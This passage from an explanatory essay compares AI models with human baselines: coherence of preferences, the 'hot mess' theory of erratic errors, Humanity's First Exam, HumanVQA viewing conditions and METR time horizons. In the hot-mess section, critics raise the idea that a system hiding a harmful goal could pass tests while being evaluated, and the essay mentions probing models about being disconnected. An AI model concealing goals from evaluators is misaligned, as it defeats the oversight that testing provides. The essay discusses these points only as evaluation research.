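A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings but 41st in the main one. Population is a matter of fact, so the likely cause is patchy knowledge. The number of rankings needed to describe a model varied a great deal. A single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, one of the newer models, on every task except jokes.

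### One person or many?

Researchers usually ask a model each question many times. Are those answers like one person's answers on different days, or like the answers of many people?

Ge and colleagues found that models were more decisive than people, but their measure compares variation in one model's answers with disagreement between people. They measured decisiveness as the proportion of answers that went to the more popular gamble. If 70% of people choose one gamble, people score 0.7, even if every one of them would make the same choice again. A model that scores 0.7 has given different answers to the same question.

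Their score for the effect of order may have the opposite flaw and make people look too consistent. If reversing the order leads 50 people to switch from A to B and another 50 from B to A, the group's percentages do not change. To find out whether a model is more consistent than a person, researchers would have to ask the same people twice, as Spicer and colleagues did.

A language model is in some ways an ideal participant for testing consistency because researchers can erase its memory between trials. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) did this in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, in which six models steered a drone, prioritised patients and invested money. Most of the models gave similar assessments of the same situation each time and then took similar risks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the danger about the same, it made its most common decision more than 99%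 of the time, compared with 80% for Grok 4.

Five of the six models also kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. People's attitudes to risk on one measure poorly predict their attitudes on another, but five models are too few to show that models in general differ from people. Sun and colleagues also gave the tasks to 100 people, whose attitudes to risk covered a wider range than the models' did. GPT-3.5's preferences varied far less over its 100 runs than people's did. A hundred runs can give a precise estimate for one model, but they are not equivalent to a sample of a hundred independent people.

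Repeated answers from a model also depend on a setting that people do not have. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Buchanan and Foster show that it works exactly like the noise in a standard economic model of choice. If a model gives options A and B internal scores of *u*(A) and *u*(B), and has to answer with one of them, then at temperature *τ*

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))/*τ*)).

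Suppose the model's score for A is 1 higher than its score for B. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses A 73% of the time, and two answers to the same question match 61% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, they match 79% of the time, and near 0 they almost always match. Temperature does not change the scores, so the model's self-agreement means little unless researchers report the temperature. A low temperature does not make a model coherent, either. The models Khan and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0 still changed their answers when the format changed.

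Chawla and colleagues prefer to compare models with many people, because models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and often from the ratings of many annotators. When the researchers analysed pooled human answers about the runaway car, they found several rankings too. The main one, which accounted for 59% of comparisons, protected children and pregnant women. Another, at 26%, protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the main human one and left out the minority view, so its repeated answers do not represent the range of views in a large group well.

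How to compare a model with people depends on what the model is used for. A developer testing a shopping assistant should compare its answers in separate conversations with one person's answers on separate occasions, varying the wording of the questions for both. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents should compare the spread of its answers with the spread among people. A model that always gives the same answer is unsuitable for this purpose, even if that answer is coherent.

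### Coherent but unlike people

A model can be more coherent than people but less like them, as the reasoning models were in Ge and colleagues' experiment. Incoherence does not make a model human-like either, since the order of the gambles swayed the conversational models more than it swayed people, and their choices still bore little resemblance to people's. Developers do not always have to choose between coherence and similarity to people. Among the models with downloadable weights, larger ones tended to be closer both to people and to the agent that maximises average payouts.

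Coherence and resemblance to people are therefore separate targets and need to be measured separately. Coherence is also not enough for a model that acts on someone's behalf because, as Andrews points out, a model can pass every test of coherence while pursuing terrible goals.

Developers have some control over those goals. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to show a chosen degree of risk aversion, and its later choices matched the target closely. In principle, an AI adviser could be as cautious as its client and more consistent, though someone would still have to decide which measure of the client's caution to trust.

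## Are AI errors more erratic than human errors?

A model with coherent preferences can still give wrong answers, and its errors, like a person's, may be mostly systematic (bias) or mostly random (noise). In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

A common fear about advanced AI is that a very capable system will relentlessly pursue a goal its developers did not intend. If intelligence brings incoherence, as the theory holds, such a system would be more likely to cause accidents than to carry out a long plan. Critics answer that a powerful enough agent could be dangerous even if it were only moderately coherent. The theory would also make human inconsistency less odd, because any AI system as intelligent as people could be expected to be at least as inconsistent.

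### Ranking coherence by opinion

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by asking fellow researchers for their opinions. Four of them listed 60 entities in total, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, all without knowing the theory. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

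Sohl-Dickstein noted that, at the same judged intelligence, the raters considered the AI models "far less coherent than living creatures". This is the closest the survey comes to a direct answer about people and machines, but it is weak evidence because the models date from 2023 or earlier and it is hard to say what it means for a chatbot and a crow to be equally intelligent.

The raters also disagreed widely about coherence, although they largely agreed about intelligence. One reason may be that the instructions described coherence in several ways. Raters had to consider how well a single fixed goal could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A thermostat does well on both counts. A large company has hundreds of goals, so it does badly on the first, but it may pursue all of them competently.

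Simple creatures' goals are also easier to recognise. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because people understand fewer of their actions. If all six raters made that mistake, averaging their rankings would not remove it. Sohl-Dickstein presented the survey as a pilot whose results were only suggestive.

### Dividing errors into bias and variance

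Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They gave AI models the same questions many times and divided the resulting errors into bias and noise, measuring the noise as variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Here the bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation of its answers. The researchers then defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

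error-incoherence = variance / error.

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means that its answers vary but are right on average.

Suppose two models repeatedly estimate the length of a train journey that takes 60 minutes.

| Model | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
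| Older | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 | 25 | 125 | 0.20 |
| Newer | 58 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0.80 |

The newer model's estimates are closer to the truth on average and vary less, so it is more reliable for a traveller. But its error-incoherence is four times as high, because its bias has shrunk much more than its variance.

The same thing can happen when answers are either right or wrong. In tests of programming, Hägele and colleagues scored a model's code 1 for each software check it passed and 0 for each it failed. If a model passes a check with probability *p*, its error on that check is 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so the better model on any single check always scores as more incoherent. A model that passes the check 70% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.7, and one that passes 90%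 of the time has 0.9.

Over a whole exam, however, a model's error-incoherence can fall if the model learns to reliably answer questions that it used to get right only sometimes. Its remaining errors will then mostly be on questions that it always gets wrong.

Critics of the research objected that a broken model which gave the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. This follows from the definition, so error-incoherence doesn't show whether a system performs well. It also doesn't measure whether a system's preferences fit together. Hägele and colleagues say they care mainly about what kind of errors a model makes, not how often it makes them. Both matter to anyone deciding whether to trust a model, so error-incoherence is useful only alongside the total error.

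### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025 that their developers have since replaced. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs, and responded to questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. In most cases, the researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

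The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the models' errors on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is not very surprising, since models reason for longer on harder questions and may also guess more on them.

To control for difficulty, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, so difficulty alone can't explain the result. This doesn't show that long reasoning makes answers erratic, because a model might reason for longer when it is already confused. When the researchers instead raised the amount of reasoning the models were allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

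The results for model size give the hot mess theory much less support. Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors than smaller ones, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models reduced their bias (systematic error) much faster than their variance (inconsistency).

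Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, but they suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI system determinedly pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

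Critics thought this went well beyond the evidence. A highly capable system could make very few errors, nearly all of them from variance, and still be effective at whatever it was trying to do. A system hiding a harmful goal might also answer exam questions correctly while researchers were testing it. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined target, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals. The method is also unsuited to tasks in which variation is sensible, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a perfectly consistent player would soon lose.

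The experiments cannot show whether the models' errors were more erratic than human errors, because they tested only AI models. The only human evidence that Hägele and colleagues set beside the results is the 2023 survey, in which people gave opinions about coherence and did not take the tests. On a physics exam, error-incoherence would be low for a student with one firm misconception and high for a student who was guessing, and which student is more like a typical person depends on the exam.

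### Easy questions, asked again and again

A newer test comes closer to comparing AI with people, because it uses questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

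The tasks come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations, which change details such as the wording or the objects but keep the same logic. Pictures are included in 79 families, and the other 57 are only text (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

Kelly and colleagues scored the answers under two main rules:

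- The single-try score is the percentage of individual answers that are correct. A model that gets 15 out of 16 answers right in a family loses credit only for the one mistake.
- The all-correct score is the percentage of families in which a model answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. One mistake in those 16 answers costs it the whole family.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% under the first rule. Under the second they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family when the researchers gave credit for at least one success in four attempts, so their failures were lapses on tasks they could do. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6% on the all-correct measure.

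The strict rule is relevant to AI agents that work through many steps without supervision. As Rojas points out, small error rates compound. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, and makes errors independently, would fail a 23-step task more often than not.

But the models' errors on this exam were far from independent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the all-correct rule (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). If its errors had been independent, it would have had about a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of giving 16 correct answers in a row, and would have failed about 41 of the 136 families. It failed about ten, so most of its errors must have been concentrated in a few families, where it was somewhat erratic, while it was almost perfectly dependable on the rest.

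Many of the difficult tasks involved pictures. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. Because the errors were not random, a user who knew this pattern could avoid many of them, for instance by not relying on a model to count objects in photographs.

### The missing human score

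How close people get to 100% on questions like these depends on the scoring rule. Faisal reports that four people independently answered each original question, and that at least three of them answered correctly on every question in the final exam. Their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. If that average covers the same questions, one of the four people was wrong on more than a third of them.

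On a single try, the leading models made fewer mistakes than people, even though the test appears to be a list of things people can do and AI can't. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the human figure covers only the original questions, while the models also answered the variations.

The human figure comes from single attempts, so it does not show how often one person would get all 16 answers right. Kelly and colleagues say the exam consists of elementary tasks on which "perfect consistency is expected", but they assume that consistency in people rather than measure it. They also say that a majority of people can complete the tasks, which is a much weaker standard than completing them every time.

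The single-attempt figure puts rough limits on people's missing all-correct score, if we assume the variations are as hard as the originals. If a typical person slipped at random on 9.2% of answers, the chance of getting all 16 in a family right would be 0.908¹⁶, or about 21%. If each person instead always succeeded on some families and always failed on others, their all-correct score would equal their single-attempt score, 90.8%. The top models' average of 85.8% lies between these limits. People's errors are probably somewhat concentrated in particular families, as the models' were, so 21% is likely too low. But we can't tell from the data whether people are more or less reliable than the best models on this exam.

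The choice of questions also favoured people. An original question was included only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and it was removed if two of the four human raters got it wrong. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses in AI models, but it can't show whether AI models or people are more erratic in general. People would look unreliable on an exam made up of multiplication problems that at least one person had got wrong and most calculators had got right.

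### Testing people and models alike

A fair comparison would start with questions chosen without regard to who fails them, such as a random sample of the tasks an office wants to hand to an AI system. Each person would have to answer every question and its variations several times, and be scored under the same all-correct rule as the models.

Repeating a question is harder with people than with models, because people remember their answers. Someone who counts five mugs in a picture and sees it again a minute later will probably say five without counting. Four identical answers would then be evidence of memory, and a person who miscounted the first time would be wrong all four times. A model that starts each attempt in a new conversation has no memory of the earlier ones. Researchers could reduce the problem by spacing the repetitions over weeks and mixing them with other questions. Without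 such gaps, people would probably look too consistent, as Spicer and colleagues' results with gambles suggest. Very long sessions could have the opposite effect, since people get bored and tired. Time limits and pay can also change human scores, so researchers would need to report them.

Each person also needs a separate score, because pooled answers, like those in Ge and colleagues' study of gambles, can make disagreement between people look like individual inconsistency. With repeated answers from each person, researchers could compare individual bias, variance and total error with the model's.

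The comparison should also let both humans and AI systems check their answers as they would at work. Averaging repeated answers reduces variance but not bias, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini on science questions. Averaging four estimates from the newer journey-time model would divide its variance by four and cut its total error from 20 to 8. Doing the same with the older model would cut its total error only from 125 to about 106. Erratic errors are therefore often easier to correct than consistent ones, provided that someone can repeat the task before acting on the answer. Averaging can't help if an AI agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment.

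Asking a second person can help more than asking the same model again, because copies of a model share the same misconceptions and two people may not. If a hospital has two doctors read each scan, the fair test is whether an AI system, with whatever checks the hospital would put on it, is more reliable than the pair.

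## Does a human score hold across people, test conditions and years?

A published human baseline is usually a single number, but it depends on who took the test, how the researchers ran it and when. Other participants, or the same participants under other conditions, might have produced a different number even if each person's answers were perfectly consistent. The same model can therefore count as better than people against one baseline but not against another.

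### Four human scores for the same questions

*HumanVQA* measured how much test conditions matter when people and AI models answer questions about pictures. Its 960 questions came from ten published tests and were divided among 153 participants. In the main experiment, every question was reduced to two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for the eyes to move, or for as long as they liked. The question appeared either before the picture or only after it. The table shows the results for the 100 people who took this version online.

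| Condition | Time to look | Question first appears | Correct answers | Questions on which everyone agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% | 21.6% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% | 24.2% |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | After the picture | 75.8% | 34.6% |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Before the picture | 81.0% | 44.8% |

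The gap of 14 points between the top and bottom rows understates the difference in what participants knew, because half the blind guesses are right. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, someone who knows a share *k* of the answers will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. On that assumption, participants knew about 34% of the answers after a glimpse and 62% after a guided search.

Twenty models answered the same questions. Thirteen scored higher than people who had glimpsed the pictures, but only six scored higher than people who had done a guided search. Whether the other seven of those thirteen did better than people depended on how the people were tested.

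Picture size hardly mattered, with human accuracy varying by only 2.7 points across widths from 2.5 to 6.7 inches. The number of answer options mattered much more. For 192 questions that had been cut to two options, restoring the others reduced the guided-search score from 73.6% to 57.8%. Most of that fall is probably due to fewer lucky guesses, since correcting for guessing gives an estimate that people knew about 47% of the answers with two options and 44% with the original set. Comparing a human score from one format with a model's score from the other would still be misleading.

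Three of the ten tests already had a published human score. For Winoground, which uses pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, the published score of 89.5% is close to the 87.5% participants scored in a guided search. For V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures, the published score is 98.95% but the guided-search score is only 60.6%, even though having two options should have made the questions easier. Participants could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. On one V\* question, 13 of the 14 models that process the picture and question together answered correctly, but at most two in five people did in any condition. Guided search therefore provides a standard procedure but does not measure the best that people can do.

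Most benchmark reports leave out the test conditions readers would need to compare human scores. Of the 101 reports in the *HumanVQA* audit, half gave no human score, and another 27.7% gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one report stated the screen resolution. The experiments may have been careful, but nobody can repeat them from the published descriptions.

Human data is scarce for language benchmarks as well as for pictures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. One remedy is a reporting standard such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they had during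 the test. It also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why.

### Giving people and machines comparable limits

To compare people and machines, test conditions need to be fair as well as known. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes what people or machines are capable of from what they do on a particular test. A person who can't make out a tiny object on a screen may still be able to reason about it. Firestone recommends giving people and machines comparable limits, either by giving the machine limits like those of human eyes and memory or by giving people limits like the machine's.

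Some computer vision systems confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. This mistake may seem less human than it is because the systems have to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say that the picture shows nothing. In a study by Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou, people who also had to choose from a list picked the machine's label much more often than chance.

The appropriate limits on how people view a picture depend on the model they are compared with. Six of the *HumanVQA* models process the picture separately from the question, so the nearest human equivalent is to view the picture freely or glimpse it before seeing the question. The other 14 process the two together, which is closer to guided search, where a person knows what to look for. The researchers recommend guided search as the usual reference because it best matches how developers test such models,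 and they would let people zoom in when a question depends on detail.

Testing people and machines under comparable limits helps show whether they have the same abilities, but it is less useful for deciding which of them should do a job. Someone choosing between a radiologist and an AI system wants to know how well each reads scans in ordinary working conditions, so restricting the radiologist to an 80-millisecond glimpse would not help them choose.

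Conditions that are ordinary for one task may be poor for another. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) examines data from a study that compared ChatGPT 3.5 with doctors who had answered 195 medical questions on Reddit. Evaluators rated 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the doctors'. The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. One doctor answered someone worried about arm pain when sneezing with a simple no. These replies are a reasonable baseline for medical advice on Reddit, but a poor guide to how the same doctors would answer a patient in their surgery.

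### Which people to test

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning about physical and social situations with more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. For a time, no model scored as high, and the closest, Claude Fable, reached 81.9%. Its creators have since crossed out the claim that people outperform every model.

Nine people are too few to settle a difference this small. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of nine people would have a standard error of about 3.3 points (10/√9), nearly twice the gap between people and Claude Fable. With a different nine people, the model could easily have scored higher. A larger sample wouldn't help much if it consisted of the researchers' friends and colleagues, who may be unusually good at such puzzles.

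The large, representative sample that Burnell and colleagues propose would address both problems. They limit it to adults with a secondary education because the abilities they want to measure usually develop fully in adulthood and through schooling. They would compare an AI system with the sample separately in each of ten areas, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition.

Matching the median human score in all ten areas is a harder standard for an AI system than matching a typical person. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every area. People who do well in one area tend to do well in others, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still score below the median in at least one area.

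A representative sample is also of little use for specialist work. Most adults could not prepare a company's month-end accounts, so beating them would not show that an AI system is a good accountant. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports results from 12 licensed accountants, hired for the study by the company Mercor, who had an average of about five and a half years' experience. In each of four tasks, they had to find the relevant numbers in a company's files and produce a table of results. Their scores ranged from 0 to about 90% and averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

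Mercor supplies data and human experts to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in research that draws attention to its benchmarks. The study also gives a narrow picture of accounting. The tasks were simplified versions of ones that Mercor had built to make AI models fail, and missing a single number could ruin a score. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. Barton acknowledges that the tasks favoured what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out work such as talking to clients.

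### How the baseline moves the date

Because the accountants' scores varied widely, the date when AI overtook them also depends on which score is the standard. OpenAI's o3 passed their average of 37% in spring 2025. Mercor's task writers had predicted that more experienced, mid-level accountants would average 55%. Mercor did not test that prediction, but if it is right, AI had passed that level by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored about 69%. The best human score, about 90%, stood until later models reached or approached 100%.

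The gap between these dates depends on how fast AI is improving. If the human standard is raised by 20 points, models that gain 5 points a month will reach it four months later, while models that gain 1 point a month will reach it 20 months later.

Another weakness of the best-person standard is that it rises with the number of people tested. The best of 12 accountants drawn at random will, on average, outperform about 92% of the profession (12/13), and the best of 1,000 about 99.9%. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the highest score in the sample because it is hard to measure the uncertainty in a maximum. But researchers can't estimate the 99th percentile from only 12 people, so a claim that AI has passed the best human accountants would need a far larger study.

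### Human time as a unit of difficulty

Once models get everything right, as they did on Mercor's tasks, a percentage score can't show any further progress. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, avoids this problem by measuring how long each task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of the tasks that it completes half the time. They estimate it by fitting the curve

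P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

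To find *t*, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and paid them bonuses for success and speed. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, which is the square root of one times four.

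People take very different amounts of time to complete the same task. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so one person might need 40 minutes for a two-hour task and another six hours. Averaging four people's times would narrow this range to a factor of about 1.7. When nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, METR used researchers' estimates, 80% of which fall within a factor of four of the true length.

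The longest tasks matter most for judging the latest models, but their human times are the most likely to be estimates rather than measurements. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 should take a person at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Time alone is an inadequate standard for such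 work, since a person can spend a week designing an evaluation and still produce a bad one.

### What an error in human time changes

Errors in METR's human completion times affect estimates of what a model can do much more than estimates of how fast models are improving. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves, but the time it takes for horizons to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling times could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

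METR estimated that the time horizons of models released since 2023 double every 131 days. At that rate, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by log₂(2.3) × 131 days, or a little over five months. That error is modest in a forecast for the next decade but serious in a claim about which model can already do a day's work.

A human score also depends on how failed attempts are counted. METR leaves them out, partly because some participants gave up for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as boredom. Their pay also gave them a reason to abandon a hard task and start another. But people who succeed may be unusually quick, so excluding everyone else can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

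Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human participants. It was about 1.5 hours, although participants were paid for up to eight hours per task. The model o3 had a longer horizon, at 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because participants had incentives to give up.

Another way to compare models with people is to find a model's horizon, here the length of task at which its success rate falls to that of people. The result can be very unstable. The online post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from one such estimate. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when AI reaches human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

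### Newcomers and experts

The people METR timed were skilled, but they had not seen the software before. Kwa and colleagues asked outside contractors to fix problems in METR's own code and compared them with the staff who maintained it. On the problems both groups attempted, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a staff member five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

Contractors' times predicted AI models' success rates better than staff times did. One task was to add simple comments to ten files. Staff needed less than five minutes, a contractor needed 93, and models failed all 30 attempts. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. A company whose employees know its systems well would learn more by timing those employees.

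The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI models, but beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

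This may be partly because people need time for things that barely slow a model down. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An hour of human time therefore represents a different amount of difficulty for a newcomer, an expert and a model, though that doesn't make it a bad unit.

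### A scale for everyone

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes a standard that would not depend on the sample at all. It would rate each test question by the share of the world's population who could answer it. The researchers define a question's level as

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *p* is that share and *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. An AI system would receive separate levels for different abilities and kinds of knowledge, 18 in all, so a strong memory for facts could not conceal weak reasoning. The researchers estimate a suitable base for each ability so that a level means the same across the scales.

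Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population on these questions, so the researchers start with results from existing tests, including PISA and TIMSS, two international studies of schoolchildren. They give a language model each question, the share of test-takers who got it right and a description of those people, and ask it to estimate what share of the world's population would get it right. The model has to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for how much people forget after they leave school.

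Suppose half the 15-year-olds in a study answer a question correctly, but the language model estimates that only a fifth of the world's population could. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the estimate moves the question from level 0.3 to level 0.7. An AI system that answers it would look more impressive only because of the estimate.

To check the method, the researchers had language models use one group's results on a test to predict the results of everyone who took it. The best versions made small errors and ranked the questions by difficulty in roughly the same order as the actual results. This is encouraging, but predicting one group of test-takers from another is easier than predicting people who haven't been tested, such as adults who never went to secondary school.

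*HumanVQA* tested 12 AI models on a related task, predicting how people would answer under each viewing condition, and found it too hard for them. The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers, but did not bring them closer to the answers people gave under that condition. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 for people. This is a good reason to check the population scale's estimates against new human samples, especially from countries and age groups that the original tests left out. It does not refute the scale, because estimating how many people will get a question right is different from reproducing their answers.

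### People get better and worse

Even a perfect sample of the world's population would go out of date, and AI is one of the causes. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The players' moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves tended to be better.

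Because a program scored the moves, some of this improvement may be players playing more like a program. But such programs beat every human player, so learning from them is a sensible way to improve. A baseline from professional players in 2015 would underestimate today's professionals.

Working with AI may also make people worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

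Chance is unlikely to explain a fall as large as 6 percentage points. But the study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain it. If the doctors did lose skill, comparing them with the AI system now would exaggerate the system's advantage, because using the system would have caused part of the gap.

### When a new baseline helps

Researchers can deal with the change in Go by dating each baseline and repeating the test every few years. The old score remains an accurate record of how professionals played in 2015, and the new one is what a program has to beat today. To separate changes in people from changes in the test, researchers should keep some questions the same and keep them secret, since published questions can end up in both people's study materials and models' training data. They should also recruit participants the same way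 each time, because otherwise a rise in the average could just mean that more capable people had signed up.

Repeating the baseline would reveal a loss of skill among doctors too, but it would not show which score to use. A hospital deciding whether to keep its AI system needs to know how its doctors perform with it, how they perform without it now, and how they performed before they had it. The hospital can measure the last of these only by testing its doctors before it introduces the system. Comparing them over the same period with doctors who have not used AI would help to show whether the system caused any decline.

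Collecting a new human baseline does not stop participants from secretly using AI to answer. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of the online workers they had hired to summarise texts had used a language model. A "human" score from such a group is partly an AI score, and later samples may be more contaminated because more people use AI. Readers can tell from the test date that this is a risk, but only supervision can reduce it. METR recorded participants' screens for most of its longer tasks and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It allowed AI tools for seven of the hardest tasks, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the human scores on those tasks too high.

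When task difficulty is measured in human time, AI use by the people being timed causes a problem. If a programmer with an AI assistant finishes an eight-hour task in two hours, and METR records the shorter time, a model that completes the task gets credit for two hours' work instead of eight. The model's time horizon could fall even though it is as capable as before. METR can keep the unit stable by still timing people who work without AI, but they are becoming less typical of the profession, and some may be out of practice.

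## Can human answers be the answer key when people disagree?

On many tests, people supply both the answer key and the score to beat. When they disagree, an AI system's score depends on whose answers the test's developers happened to collect. Using professionals doesn't avoid the problem, because they often disagree far more than their employers expect.

### How far professionals disagree

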